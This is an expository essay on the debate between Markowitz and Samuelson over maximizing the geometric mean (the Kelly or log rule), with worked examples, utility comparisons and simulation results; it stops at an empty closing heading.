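# Markowitz's 1976 defence of geometric-mean maximization against Samuelson's objection

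## The rule and what it guarantees in the long run

The log rule is for people who invest or bet repeatedly and reinvest what they win. In each period they choose the investment whose return has the highest expected logarithm. Over a long enough run, they will almost certainly end up richer than anyone who keeps to an investment with a lower expected logarithm. Harry Markowitz, the economist who founded modern portfolio theory in the 1950s, recommended the rule to long-run investors in 1959 and defended it again in *Investment for the Long Run* (1976). The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the long-run theorem but objected that the rule suits only people who value wealth by its logarithm, however long they go on investing. He was still making this objection late in life, and in *The backward art of investing money* he called the greatest probability of winning the biggest lottery a "stupid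 desideratum".

The rule has many names. De Santiago and Estrada's *Geometric Mean Maximization* lists the Kelly criterion, the growth optimal portfolio and maximum expected log, among others.

### Compounding and the geometric mean

Returns multiply when an investor reinvests everything. Let R be the growth factor for a period, meaning wealth at the end divided by wealth at the start. One dollar then becomes

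W_T = R₁ × R₂ × … × R_T

after T periods. A 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75 cents (1.5 × 0.5), even though the two growth factors average exactly 1. So the ordinary average is a poor guide to where a compounding investor ends up. The better guide is the geometric mean, the steady growth factor that would have led to the same final wealth.

For a gamble with outcomes R₁, R₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the geometric mean is R₁^p₁ × R₂^p₂ × …, which equals exp(E log R). Because the exponential function is increasing, the investment with the highest expected log R also has the highest geometric mean.

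Suppose an investor can hold cash, which earns nothing, or a stock that turns each dollar into either $4 or 25 cents every period, with equal probability. The stock's expected growth factor is 2.125, but its geometric mean is √(4 × 0.25) = 1. An investor who keeps everything in the stock and gets as many good periods as bad ones finishes with the amount they started with.

Now let the investor put a fraction f of their wealth in the stock and keep the rest in cash. The growth factor is 1 + 3f in a good period and 1 − 0.75f in a bad one, so

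E log R = ½ log[(1 + 3f)(1 − 0.75f)] = ½ log(1 + 2.25f − 2.25f²).

The expression f − f² peaks at f = ½, so under the log rule the investor puts half of their wealth in the stock. Of each dollar, the fifty cents in the stock becomes either $2 or 12.5 cents. Adding the fifty cents held in cash gives growth factors of 2.5 and 0.625, and their geometric mean is √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25.

The half-and-half portfolio grows at a geometric mean rate of 25% a period, although each asset held alone has a geometric mean growth factor of 1. This growth depends on the investor rebalancing to half and half each period, by selling some stock after a good period and buying some after a bad one. The portfolio's expected growth factor is 1.5625, lower than the 2.125 for stock alone.

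### Why the higher geometric mean wins

Taking logarithms turns the product of growth factors into a sum. For an investor who starts with one dollar,

(1/T) log W_T = (1/T)(log R₁ + log R₂ + … + log R_T).

If the odds are the same in every period and no period's result affects another's, the right-hand side is an average of independent draws from one distribution. By the strong law of large numbers, it converges to E log R with probability one.

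Two investors, P and Q, start with equal wealth and face the same market. If W_P and W_Q are their wealth after T periods, the average (1/T) log(W_P/W_Q) tends to d, the difference between their expected logs. If d is positive, the average stays above d/2 from some period onward, so P's wealth is more than e^(dT/2) times Q's. P then stays ahead permanently, and the ratio of their wealth grows without limit.

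In the stock example, each good period multiplies the half-stock investor's wealth relative to the all-stock investor's by 0.625, and each bad period multiplies it by 2.5. The all-stock investor is therefore ahead only when more than about 66% of periods have been good. The chance of that is 50% after one period, 17% after ten, and about 1 in 2,300 after a hundred.

The period at which P takes the lead for good is random, however, and can be arbitrarily late. P can also suffer heavy losses along the way, even while it is ahead of its rivals. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016), who defends the rule, describes a simulation in which a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% edge, staking the amounts the log rule prescribes. Over 1,000 runs, the median final fortune was $17,269, and 166 runs ended above $100,000.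 But 130 runs ended at or below the initial $1,000, and the worst ended at $18.

The proof needs several assumptions besides independent periods with constant odds:

- The investor knows the odds, reinvests everything and withdraws nothing.
- Money is divisible, and rebalancing costs nothing.
- E log R is finite for both investors. A single outcome that wipes out everything has a logarithm of minus infinity and drags the geometric mean to zero, whatever the other outcomes are.

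The logarithm appears only because winnings are reinvested. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler whose wife allows him to bet a dollar a week but won't let him reinvest the winnings. Because his gains add up instead of multiplying, he should take the bet with the highest expected payoff each week.

### From Bernoulli to Algoet and Cover

In 1738, long before anyone proved a theorem about growth, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. His *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (the English title, from 1954) derives a logarithmic utility function from that assumption and values a gamble as the geometric mean of the possible final fortunes minus the starting fortune. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair game, each holds a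 prospect worth √(50 × 150), or just under 87 ducats, so by Bernoulli's reckoning both lose by playing. His argument concerns what money is worth to a person facing a single gamble and does not rely on repetition.

Kelly reached the same formula while looking for a meaning for Claude Shannon's rate of transmission, the measure of how much information a noisy channel carries, in cases where nobody was encoding messages. His gambler receives tips over such a channel and bets on them at even odds. If the tips are right with probability q, betting everything each time maximizes expected capital but leads to ruin with probability one. The stake that maximizes the growth rate is 2q − 1 of current capital, or 20% for tips that are right 60% of the time. The resulting growth rate equals Shannon's rate. Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers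 applies to them. He insisted that it had nothing to do with how the gambler valued money. He acknowledged that he had proved his result only against rivals who also bet fixed fractions.

Henry Latané brought the idea to investment in *Rational Decision Making in Portfolio Management* (1957), a doctoral thesis whose argument reached print in 1959. He proposed the geometric mean as a practical criterion for a portfolio manager who chooses again every year. He illustrated it with a coin-tossing game in which a blue ticket pays 2.25 per dollar on heads and 0.50 on tails, while a green ticket pays 1.75 and 0.75. Blue has the higher expected return, but green has the higher geometric mean (about 1.15 against 1.06). After 100 tosses with everything reinvested, blue is ahead only if at least 62 tosses came up heads, which has a probability of about 1%. Latané treated this "maximum chance" standard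 as a rational alternative to maximizing expected utility, which Samuelson did not accept.

Markowitz gave the subject chapter VI, "Return in the Long Run", of *Portfolio Selection* (1959). A later chapter covers what he called the expected utility maxim, so both sides of the later dispute were already in one book. He also tied the log rule to his own method, which ranks portfolios by the mean and variance of their returns. As de Santiago and Estrada report, he suggested approximating the expected log by

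ln(1 + μ) − σ²/[2(1 + μ)²],

where μ is the mean return and σ² its variance. The second term shows how volatility eats into growth. The approximation works for moderate returns and fails badly for wild ones. In the stock example it puts the geometric mean at about 1.31 for the half-stock investor and 1.44 for the all-stock investor, when the true figures are 1.25 and 1. It even gets the ranking wrong.

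Kelly had left open whether a strategy that varies its stakes during the game could beat the log rule. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), settled this for independent repetitions of a game with finitely many outcomes. Even if a rival uses the whole history of play, the ratio of the rival's fortune to the log bettor's converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most one. If the rival's shortfalls in expected log add up to infinity, the ratio goes to zero. A rival who takes one different gamble at the start, wins it and then copies the log bettor can stay ahead forever, but only by a fixed factor. Breiman also showed that, under a mild technical condition, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach a target fortune as the target grows without limit. He concluded that the log strategy seemed asymptotically best "by all reasonable standards", having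 tested it on the size of the fortune relative to a rival's and the time taken to reach a goal, but not on expected utility.

Real markets don't offer the same independent gamble every year. In *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, Algoet and Cover (1988) dropped the assumption that they do. Their investor maximizes the expected log return given everything known so far, and returns can depend on the past in any way. No rival can keep exceeding this investor's wealth by a factor that grows exponentially, so the strategy is "asymptotically optimal", meaning that no other has a higher long-run growth rate. Algoet and Cover knew of Samuelson's view that the logarithm is one utility function among many, and they hoped their results would persuade readers that it was more fundamental than that.

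### Utility, risk aversion and the gap between the two standards

Samuelson's argument starts from expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. Merton (1977), in *On the microeconomic theory of investment*, sets out the standard one-period problem, in which the investor chooses the portfolio that maximizes the expected value of U(W), where W is wealth at the end of the period. When there are many periods, a utility of final wealth depends only on the amount held at the end, and the function does not change with the number of periods.

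Much of the debate uses power utility, U(W) = W^a/a, where a ≠ 0. Setting a = ½ gives a square-root function, and a = −1 gives −1/W. The logarithm is the limiting case as a goes to zero, because subtracting the constant 1/a from U changes no choices and the result, (W^a − 1)/a, tends to log W.

Relative risk aversion, −W U″(W)/U′(W), measures how sharply the value of an extra dollar falls for a given percentage rise in wealth, and a higher number means more caution. For power utility, U′ is W^(a−1) and U″ is (a − 1)W^(a−2), so relative risk aversion is 1 − a at every level of wealth. For logarithmic utility it is 1.

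An agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. A square-root investor with one dollar in the stock has an expected √W of (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, which is the square root of 1.5625, so the all-stock gamble is worth about $1.56 to that investor. Here are the one-period certainty equivalents for three investors who each start with a dollar, along with the fraction from zero to one that each would choose to stake.

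| Utility of final wealth | Relative risk aversion | All stock | Half stock | All cash | Best stake in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (a = ½) | ½ | $1.56 | $1.41 | $1.00 | All |
| Logarithm | 1 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $1.00 | One half |
| −1/W (a = −1) | 2 | $0.47 | $1.00 | $1.00 | Two ninths |

With log utility, the certainty equivalent is the geometric mean of final wealth, so Bernoulli's agent and Kelly's gambler place the same bets, though for unrelated reasons. The other two investors have different goals, and neither has miscalculated.

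The long-run theorem concerns which investor is ahead and hardly takes account of the margin, whereas expected utility gives weight to the size of every outcome. After a hundred periods, the all-stock investor has about 1 chance in 2,300 of leading the half-stock investor, but an expected wealth more than 20 trillion times as large. Almost all of that average comes from the extremely unlikely cases with 90 or more good periods. An agent whose utility is proportional to wealth would still take the all-stock position, knowing that it will almost certainly finish behind. Kelly noticed the difficulty in 1956. He wrote that if the game were to stop after N bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued being broke against possessing a fortune, and he then turned to a game that never stops.

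## Samuelson's two arguments about repeated risks

Samuelson's two arguments, which people often merge, both concern games that end. In 1963 he wrote about bets of a fixed size, whose results add up. Only his papers of 1969, 1971 and 1979 attack the log rule, and they concern wealth that an investor keeps reinvesting, so that results multiply.

### The colleague who wanted a hundred bets

Samuelson once offered some lunch companions a bet on the toss of a coin. They could choose the side, and would win $200 if right and lose $100 if wrong. In Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), one "distinguished scholar" refuses because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but says he would take a hundred such bets. In a conversation that Merton (2018) published as *Samuelson Interview*, Samuelson later revealed that the man was the head of his own department.

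The colleague thought that the law of averages would make him virtually sure to come out ahead, and he was right about the odds. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and lose money only if he calls 33 or fewer tosses correctly, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. But his largest possible loss had grown from $100 to $10,000, and Samuelson objected that a high probability of gain wasn't enough to justify risking a loss that large.

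Samuelson proved that people who maximize expected utility must refuse any finite sequence of such bets if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach along the way. For a hundred bets, those levels range from $9,900 below their starting wealth to $19,800 above it.

The proof works backwards from the last toss. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, one more bet lowers expected utility at the bettor's resulting wealth, so 100 bets are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 bets are worse than 98, and so on down to none. Each toss is more than fair in dollars but unfair in utility, so a series of them is also unfair in utility.

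The premise holds, for example, for an investor with the utility function −e^(−cW), whose attitude to a bet of a given size does not depend on wealth. If c is 0.005, this investor would pay about $1.65 to avoid the single bet, and the amount grows in exact proportion to the number of bets, reaching about $165 for a hundred.

Samuelson also considered the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off, which would support his colleague. This is close to Latané's "maximum chance" standard. Samuelson pointed out that anyone who follows it must accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million. The rule can also lead to circular choices. Suppose X offers slightly better than even odds of a small gain, with a large loss otherwise, and Z offers slightly better than even odds of a small loss, with a large gain otherwise. Someone following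 the rule would choose X over doing nothing, and doing nothing over Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X almost three times in four, so the same person would also choose Z over X.

These circles disappear when investors compare fixed stakes over a long enough run, because the investor with the higher expected log is then almost certain to be ahead, and expected logs can't form a circle. The million-dollar bet is the more serious problem for the log rule's defenders, because the long-run theorem is also mostly about who finishes ahead, not by how much.

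### Who would refuse one bet and take a hundred?

Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying the theorem too broadly. If the single bet becomes acceptable at higher levels of wealth, and losses at lower levels don't carry an infinite penalty, a long sequence of bets may be worth taking even for someone who would refuse one.

Most of the investors in this debate do become more willing to take a bet of a given size as they get richer. A log investor with wealth W accepts the single bet if

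(W + 200)(W − 100) > W²,

which means having more than $200. At exactly $200 the bet either doubles the investor's money or halves it, and the geometric mean is 1. Two bets require about $248. A binding contract for a hundred requires more than $10,000, because a hundred losses in a row would otherwise leave nothing or less. The chance of such a run is 1 in 2^100, but under log utility no possible gain makes up for it. A log investor with $5,000 therefore takes the one bet and refuses the hundred, the reverse of what the colleague wanted.

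This pattern is quite general among people whose aversion to a risk of a given dollar size falls as they get richer. In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) proved that, for small bets, the wealth these people need before accepting a package rises with the number of bets in it. For larger bets, he calculated the thresholds under power utility. With a relative risk aversion of 2, an investor needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven. Whelan concluded that the concession in the footnote went too far, at least for these people. He also criticized the backward reasoning as a general method. For instance, a log investor with $225 accepts one bet but refuses a package of two, so judging the bets one at a time gives the wrong answer about the package.

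The economist Stephen Ross had reached a more favourable conclusion about long sequences in 1999. As Whelan describes his result, people who refuse one good bet will accept a long enough series of them if there is a limit to how much utility they can lose and no limit to how much they can gain. Ross allowed bettors to end up with large negative wealth, which Whelan ruled out, so the two results cover different cases.

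The colleague's refusal of the single bet may be the strangest part of his answer. By Whelan's calculations, someone with just over $10,000 and power utility would need a relative risk aversion above 8.5 to refuse the hundred bets, and above 48 to refuse the single bet. Whelan suspects that the colleague was joking or felt losses more keenly than gains, whatever his total wealth. Samuelson's terms committed him to all hundred tosses. The case would have been different if he could stop whenever he liked, because the economist Christian Gollier showed in 1996 that this option can make an otherwise unacceptable bet worth taking.

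The philosopher Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, defends the colleague by questioning expected utility itself. He shows that the backward argument relies on a principle called Event-Wise Dominance. According to this principle, if you can divide the possibilities into events such that you would prefer A to B whichever event occurs, you must prefer A to B before you know which event will occur. Here the events are the possible results of the first 99 tosses. Given any of these results, the colleague would rather not add another bet, so by this principle he should prefer 99 bets to 100.

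But the events could also include the result of the last toss, and then the extra bet is better in half the cases. Stefánsson asks why the coarser division should settle the matter. Someone who cares about the spread of results across a whole package may reasonably value a bet differently when it comes with others. He concludes that the argument begs the question against people who reject expected utility's treatment of risk.

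I find this persuasive as a defence of moderate risk aversion, but it can't help someone who, like Markowitz, defends the log rule and accepts expected utility.

 Samuelson's theorem was in any case only about people who maximize expected utility, and his colleague had assured him that he was one.

Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2, because spreading a risk over many small bets makes it safer, while adding more bets of the same size increases the amount at stake. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss. The largest loss for each of the insurer's owners stays the same only if the number of owners doubles too.

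Log investors also adjust the size of their bets. If they can stake any amount on this coin, they bet a quarter of their current wealth, which multiplies that wealth by 1.5 after a win and by 0.75 after a loss. A log investor with $200 has nothing to gain from a single $100 bet and must refuse a contract for a hundred such bets. But with stakes of a quarter of current wealth, 50 wins and 50 losses would turn the $200 into about $72,000. The 1963 theorem does not apply to bets whose size changes with wealth.

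### Why the horizon makes no difference

By 1969 Samuelson had turned to reinvested wealth. He wanted to test the common belief that people thirty years from retirement can safely hold more stock because good and bad years will average out. He told Merton that this was a misunderstanding of the limit laws of statistics. An investor with constant relative risk aversion who faces independent returns should hold the same portfolio with one year to go as with 100,000. The economist Jan Mossin had published a similar analysis in 1968.

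To see why, take an investor with power utility who is about to make the last decision. If current wealth is W and the last growth factor is R, expected utility is

E[(WR)^a]/a = W^a × E[R^a]/a.

Wealth enters only as a positive multiplier, so the best fraction to stake is the same for rich and poor. One period earlier, the investor knows that the final period will multiply expected utility by a fixed positive number, whatever happens now, so that number doesn't affect the best fraction either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so if the odds are the same in every period, the investor stakes the same fraction each time. With log utility, the periods' contributions add instead of multiplying, and the conclusion is the same.

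Economists call such an investor myopic, meaning that making the best choice for each period separately is also best for the whole horizon. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* generalizes Mossin's result by showing that only log and power utility (including the linear case) have this property when returns are independent. Only log utility has it when returns are correlated over time.

In his essay for Institutional Investor, Samuelson cast himself as a maximizer of the geometric mean and his wife as someone more cautious. He wrote that if returns are truly random, each should keep their own share of stocks the same at 60 as at 30. He accepted other reasons for the young to hold more stock. For example, they may be able to work harder if their investments do badly, and the cautious among them should hold more if bad years tend to be followed by good ones.

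### Three investors and one stock

The stock that turns a dollar into $4 or 25 cents and the three investors compared earlier come from Samuelson's letters to Ziemba. Samuelson called the investors Tom (√W), Dick (log W) and Harriet (−1/W).

If γ is an investor's relative risk aversion, the best stake f is the one at which a slightly larger stake would add as much expected utility in good periods as it takes away in bad ones:

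3(1 + 3f)^(−γ) = 0.75(1 − 0.75f)^(−γ).

Rearranging gives

(1 + 3f)/(1 − 0.75f) = 4^(1/γ).

For Tom, γ is ½, so the factor that multiplies his wealth should be 16 times as large in a good period as in a bad one, and he stakes everything. For Dick the ratio is 4, so he stakes half his wealth. For Harriet it is 2, so she stakes two ninths of hers. These stakes do not depend on the number of periods.

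Now suppose Dick persuades the other two to adopt his stake. Because the periods are independent, the certainty equivalent of a dollar invested for T periods is the one-period figure raised to the power T.

| Investor and stake | Certainty equivalent after 1 period | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Tom, all in stock | $1.56 | $86.74 |
| Tom, half in stock | $1.41 | $30.24 |
| Harriet, two ninths in stock | $1.11 | $2.87 |
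| Harriet, half in stock | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Following Dick's advice divides the certainty equivalent by 10/9 in every period for both of them, so the harm compounds. After ten periods their certainty equivalent is about 65% lower than it could have been, and after a hundred it is lower by a factor of more than 37,000. Samuelson asked in his letters whether the harm from one period could fade with repetition, and answered that it could not.

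His general result appeared in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in 2011). It states that for every power utility except the logarithmic limit, the log rule is suboptimal over any number of periods and never becomes a good approximation to the best strategy.

### A ceiling on utility

The log rule might seem more likely to suit Harriet than Tom, because her utility can't rise above zero. Enormous fortunes therefore add very little for her, whereas Tom pursues them even though he will almost certainly never get them.

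Even so, the log rule is a poor choice for her. It puts half of her money in the stock, so her wealth grows by a factor of 2.5 or 0.625 each period. The reciprocals, 0.4 and 1.6, average exactly 1, so her expected utility stays at −1 however long she invests, the same as if she kept everything in cash. With two ninths in the stock, the growth factors are 5/3 and 5/6, and their reciprocals average 0.9. Her expected utility is then −0.9^T, which rises towards zero as T grows.

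This may look absurd, since the log stake would almost certainly make her rich. If 50 of a hundred periods are good, it turns $1 into about $4.9 billion, while her own stake turns $1 into about $13.6 million. Dick has roughly a 96% chance of being ahead of her after a hundred periods. Yet to her, a hundred periods of betting his stake are worth only $1.

More than 99% of the expected loss of utility under the log stake comes from the very worst runs, those with 30 or fewer good periods out of a hundred. The chance of such a run is only about 1 in 25,000, but it would leave Harriet with less than half a cent. On her utility scale, falling from $1 to half a cent loses 199 units, while rising from $1 to any fortune gains less than one. An upper limit on utility is therefore not enough to justify the log rule if utility has no lower limit.

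Harriet needn't be typical for Samuelson's argument to work, because one investor with consistent preferences who does worse under the log rule at every horizon is enough to refute the claim that the rule suits everyone in the long run. Few people may share her feelings about losing almost everything. Samuelson thought that her utility function fitted Wall Street data well, but ordinary market returns are weak evidence of how people value a loss of 99.5% of their wealth.

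It is less clear who made that claim. Ziemba replied that there was no controversy, because the log rule maximizes only log utility and its supporters had never argued otherwise. He also relayed the economist Michael Stutzer's suggestion that Samuelson was responding to a claim or conjecture of Latané's, probably in a footnote, and that later readers wrongly applied the criticism to sound results about growth.

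Samuelson never denied those results. He wrote *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979) almost entirely in words of one syllable, and began by granting that the log investor will, "with odds that go to one as N soars", beat someone who follows their own taste for risk, but he saw no reason for that person to adopt the log investor's strategy.

All of this assumes that investors care about their final wealth. In 1971 Samuelson considered investors who instead maximize their expected average compound return. He agreed that this goal leads to the log rule in the long run, but he called the goal arbitrary.

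## Markowitz's reply: what should stay fixed as the horizon grows

Samuelson compared games of one, ten and a hundred periods, and gave the investor the same utility function of final wealth in each. Markowitz accepted the mathematics but questioned keeping the utility function fixed. In *Investment for the Long Run* he first considers a sequence of longer and longer games, then other ways to formalize the sequence, and finally games that never end. He restated the argument in 2006, in passages that Ziemba quotes.

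Markowitz begins the restatement by conceding that if the utility function for final wealth stays the same as the game lengthens, the utility an investor gets from the log rule "does not even approach that supplied by the optimal strategy". But if the utility function for the growth rate stays the same instead, the log rule is asymptotically optimal.

### Valuing the growth rate

An investor starts with one dollar and has W_T dollars after T periods. The average compound growth factor is g = W_T^(1/T), and the investor values it by a function V(g) that does not depend on T. Suppose V is increasing, continuous and bounded.

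For someone following the log rule,

g = exp[(1/T)(log R₁ + … + log R_T)],

which converges with probability one to the geometric mean, G = exp(E log R). Because V is continuous, V(g) converges to V(G). That isn't quite enough, since ever rarer outcomes could still carry ever larger utilities and keep the average away from V(G). A bounded V rules this out, so the expected value of V(g) also converges to V(G). By the same reasoning, anyone who keeps to a portfolio with a lower geometric mean H ends up with only V(H).

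A rival might also vary the stakes, or choose a different strategy for each horizon. In the stock example, a rival who stakes a fraction f has a growth factor of (1 + 3f)/2.5 times the log investor's in a good period and (1 − 0.75f)/0.625 times it in a bad one. The average of the two is

(0.2 + 0.6f) + (0.8 − 0.6f) = 1

for every f. So the rival's wealth, divided by the log investor's, has an expected value of one at every horizon, however the rival bets. (In other markets it is at most one.) A positive quantity with an average of one can exceed e^(εT) with a probability of at most e^(−εT). For any small ε, then, the chance that the rival's compound growth factor is more than e^ε times the log investor's vanishes as T grows. With V bounded, those cases add nothing in the limit, and no strategy can beat V(G).

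Now let V be the square root. It has no upper bound in general, but g always lies between ¼ and 4 in this game, so V is bounded where it matters. The periods are independent, so the expected score is

E√g = (E[R^(1/(2T))])^T.

The table gives this score for the all-stock and half-stock portfolios. It also gives the best stake at each horizon for this investor and for a more cautious one with V(g) = −1/g.

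| Periods | Score, all stock | Score, half stock | Best stake, V = √g | Best stake, V = −1/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.250 | 1.186 | 100% | 22% |
| 2 | 1.125 | 1.152 | 69% | 31% |
| 10 | 1.024 | 1.125 | 53% | 45% |
| 100 | 1.002 | 1.119 | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Limit | 1 | 1.118 | 50% | 50% |

Over one period, these investors choose as Samuelson's Tom and Harriet do. Over two periods, the half-stock portfolio already scores higher than the all-stock one. Over a hundred periods, the bold and cautious investors both stake almost exactly what Dick does.

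Their bets converge because a fixed V implies a utility of final wealth that changes with the horizon. Write it as U_T(W) = V(W^(1/T)). Its slope is

U_T′(W) = V′(g) × g/(TW).

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to log W gives a relative risk aversion over final wealth of

1 + (r − 1)/T,

where r = −g V″(g)/V′(g) is the relative risk aversion of V. If r is ½, the investor's risk aversion over wealth is ½ for one period, 0.75 for two and 0.995 for a hundred. Whatever value r starts from, the result tends to 1, which is the risk aversion of log utility.

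The loss from following the log rule also shrinks as the horizon grows. In certainty equivalents, the square-root investor who uses the log stake instead of their own best stake gives up 10% of final wealth over one period, 3.8% over two, 0.6% over ten and 0.06% over a hundred. Tom, who applies the square-root function to wealth, gives up 10% in every period.

### Does this justify the log rule or assume it?

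The theorem is sound, but its conclusion depends mainly on the decision to hold V fixed as the horizon grows. For a given number of periods, any utility of final wealth can be rewritten as a utility of the growth rate, and vice versa. An investor with a single horizon of a hundred periods could therefore use either description and make the same choices. Samuelson and Markowitz disagreed about which attitude carries over from one horizon to another, and a theorem about compounding can't settle that.

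Holding V fixed has the awkward consequence that the value an investor places on a prospect depends on how long the game lasts, even though the money would buy the same things. Suppose the square-root investor's final fortune will be either $4 or 25 cents, with equal probability. They value this prospect at $1.56 if the game lasts one period, but at only about half a cent more than $1 if it lasts a hundred.

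The investor also has to decide when to start measuring growth. Someone who has played 99 of 100 periods and still measures growth from the beginning stakes 50.3% in the final one. If they measure growth only from the start of the last period, they have a one-period horizon and stake everything. An investor who maximizes a fixed utility of final wealth doesn't face this conflict.

Samuelson's choice also has odd consequences for growth rates. To keep Harriet's risk aversion over wealth at 2 for a hundred periods, r must be 101. She would then regard equal chances of growing at 10% or 30% a period as no better than growing at 10.8% for certain. For Tom, r must be −49, so he seeks risk in his growth rate. In dollars, however, Harriet is indifferent between a sure $27,561 and equal chances of $13,781 or about $248 billion. People who find her answer unreasonable might blame her particular utility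 function rather than conclude that they should value growth rates.

Some investors have reasons to care about the rate. A mutual fund manager, for example, may keep or lose clients because of the fund's compound annual return. But a person saving for retirement needs the final sum to pay for housing and food. Samuelson's assumption seems better for that person, and Markowitz's first argument gives them no reason to change their stake.

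Investors with log utility rank strategies the same way whether they value final wealth or the growth rate, because log W_T = T log g.

### Games that never end

Markowitz's second argument does not depend on a utility function but on the long-run theorem that P, the portfolio with the higher expected log, eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. In the 2006 passage that Ziemba quotes, Markowitz called it "an unobjectionable use of language" to say that P therefore does better in the long run. Ziemba adds that the 1976 paper extended the argument beyond identical, independent periods.

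In the stock example, the expected ratio of the all-stock investor's wealth to the half-stock investor's stays constant from one period to the next. So if the half-stock investor is ever 100 times as rich, the all-stock investor has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever catching up. A lead that large typically takes about 21 periods to build. But no finite lead guarantees that the other investor will never catch up, so nobody can know that the permanent lead has begun.

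The ratio tends to zero with probability one even though its expected value is always one. In *Asset Returns in the Long Run*, Martin (2008) finds the same pattern across asset markets. Any asset's expected return, adjusted for time and risk, is one at every horizon, but a typical asset's realized adjusted return goes to zero. Rare, extreme news accounts for the difference. In the stock example, after a hundred periods, more than 99% of the average comes from runs with at least 70 good periods, which have a probability of about 1 in 25,000.

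Another approach is to build the unending game into an investor's preferences. *Optimal Portfolio Decision Making Where the Horizon is Infinite* proves that the log rule is optimal for anyone whose utility depends only on the "tail" of their wealth sequence, meaning that no finite stretch of the sequence affects their utility. The engineer David Luenberger extended this approach in *A preference foundation for log mean-variance criteria in portfolio choice problems* (1993).

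Luenberger starts with preferences over deterministic wealth paths and assumes that only the tail of a path matters. He then extends those preferences to random paths by treating paths as equivalent if they agree with probability one. With independent returns, any event that depends only on the tail has probability zero or one, so there is no uncertainty left for an expected utility to average over. In the stock game, for example, the half-stock investor's wealth is certain to rise above 1.2^T eventually and stay there, and certain not to rise above 1.3^T and stay there.

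Luenberger shows that, under suitable conditions, a utility function of this kind depends only on E log R if it is the limit of some function of wealth and time. He calls such functions simple. His compound functions subtract the average growth trend from log wealth and then account for the remaining fluctuations. They depend on both the mean and the variance of log R, so an investor can trade one against the other. He writes that infinite repetition "hammers" every utility function into this form.

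This answers a technical objection that Merton and Samuelson raised in 1974. According to Ziemba, they pointed out that the limit of expected utility over ever longer horizons is not itself an expected utility. That is not a problem for Luenberger's theory, which does not assume the axioms of expected utility. But the theory has a serious drawback, because an investor who cares only about the tail is indifferent between two wealth paths that eventually merge, even if one makes them rich all along and the other leaves them with a single cent for a million periods first.

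Investors consume at finite times, and Samuelson's 1969 model values the consumption that their wealth pays for in each period. It does so through the sum of β^t u(c_t), where c_t is consumption in period t and β is a discount factor below one. If β is 0.95, more than half the total weight falls on the first fourteen periods. Markowitz acknowledged in 2006 that P's eventual lead does not necessarily mean that an investor with "a finite life and imminent consumption needs" should choose P.

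Kardaras, Obłój and Platen (2018) offer a more recent defence in *The Numéraire Property and Long-Term Growth Optimality for Drawdown-Constrained Investments*. They note that investors live through only one history of the market, and infer that beating other strategies along that single path is an appealing goal. In their model, investors express caution by setting a floor, such as half of the highest wealth they have reached so far, and considering only strategies that never take their wealth below it. One of these strategies outgrows all the others. It divides wealth between the log portfolio and a safer asset, in proportions that depend on how far wealth has fallen from its peak.

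This makes the log rule more usable for cautious people, but the appeal to a single history is weaker than it looks. Expected-utility maximizers also live through only one history, and they use probabilities because they don't know which one it will be. The history an investor sees is also finite.

### How long is the long run?

The simulation of 700 favourable bets mentioned earlier gives a sense of the time involved. It uses five kinds of bet, which Ziemba and Donald Hausch published in 1986. They range from an even-money bet that wins 57% of the time to a 5-to-1 bet that wins 19% of the time. The log rule puts 14% of current wealth on the first and 2.8% on the last. A "half Kelly" bettor stakes half as much.

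Here is how the two bettors fared in 1,000 runs, each starting with $1,000.

| Final wealth | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $18 | $145 |
| Median | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Mean | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Highest | $483,883 | $111,770 |
| Runs above $500 | 916 | 990 |
| Runs above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs above $10,000 | 598 | 480 |
| Runs above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Half Kelly reduced the number of runs that failed to make money from 130 to 46, but it eliminated nearly all the very large fortunes. Ziemba also reports a later set of 2,000 runs, in which the worst full Kelly run ended at $4 and a bettor staking three quarters of the Kelly amount passed $10,000 slightly more often than the full Kelly bettor did (1,185 runs against 1,175).

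The long-run theorem is of little use for comparing these two bettors after only 700 bets. By a normal approximation to their winnings, full Kelly has about a 72% chance of being ahead of half Kelly at that point. Raising that chance to 99% would take roughly 11,000 bets.

How long the log rule takes to outperform depends heavily on the risk. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the long run can be "quite long" for business ventures and undiversified speculative shares, while the log rule can "virtually dominate" within a moderate number of plays when risk is low. Ziemba's most extreme case is a lottery in which unpopular numbers give the buyer an edge of 82.7%. Almost all of the edge comes from the top two prizes, so the log rule buys only 65 one-dollar tickets for every $10 million of wealth. The buyer would need millions of years to have a high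 probability of a large gain.

### The log portfolio as an upper limit

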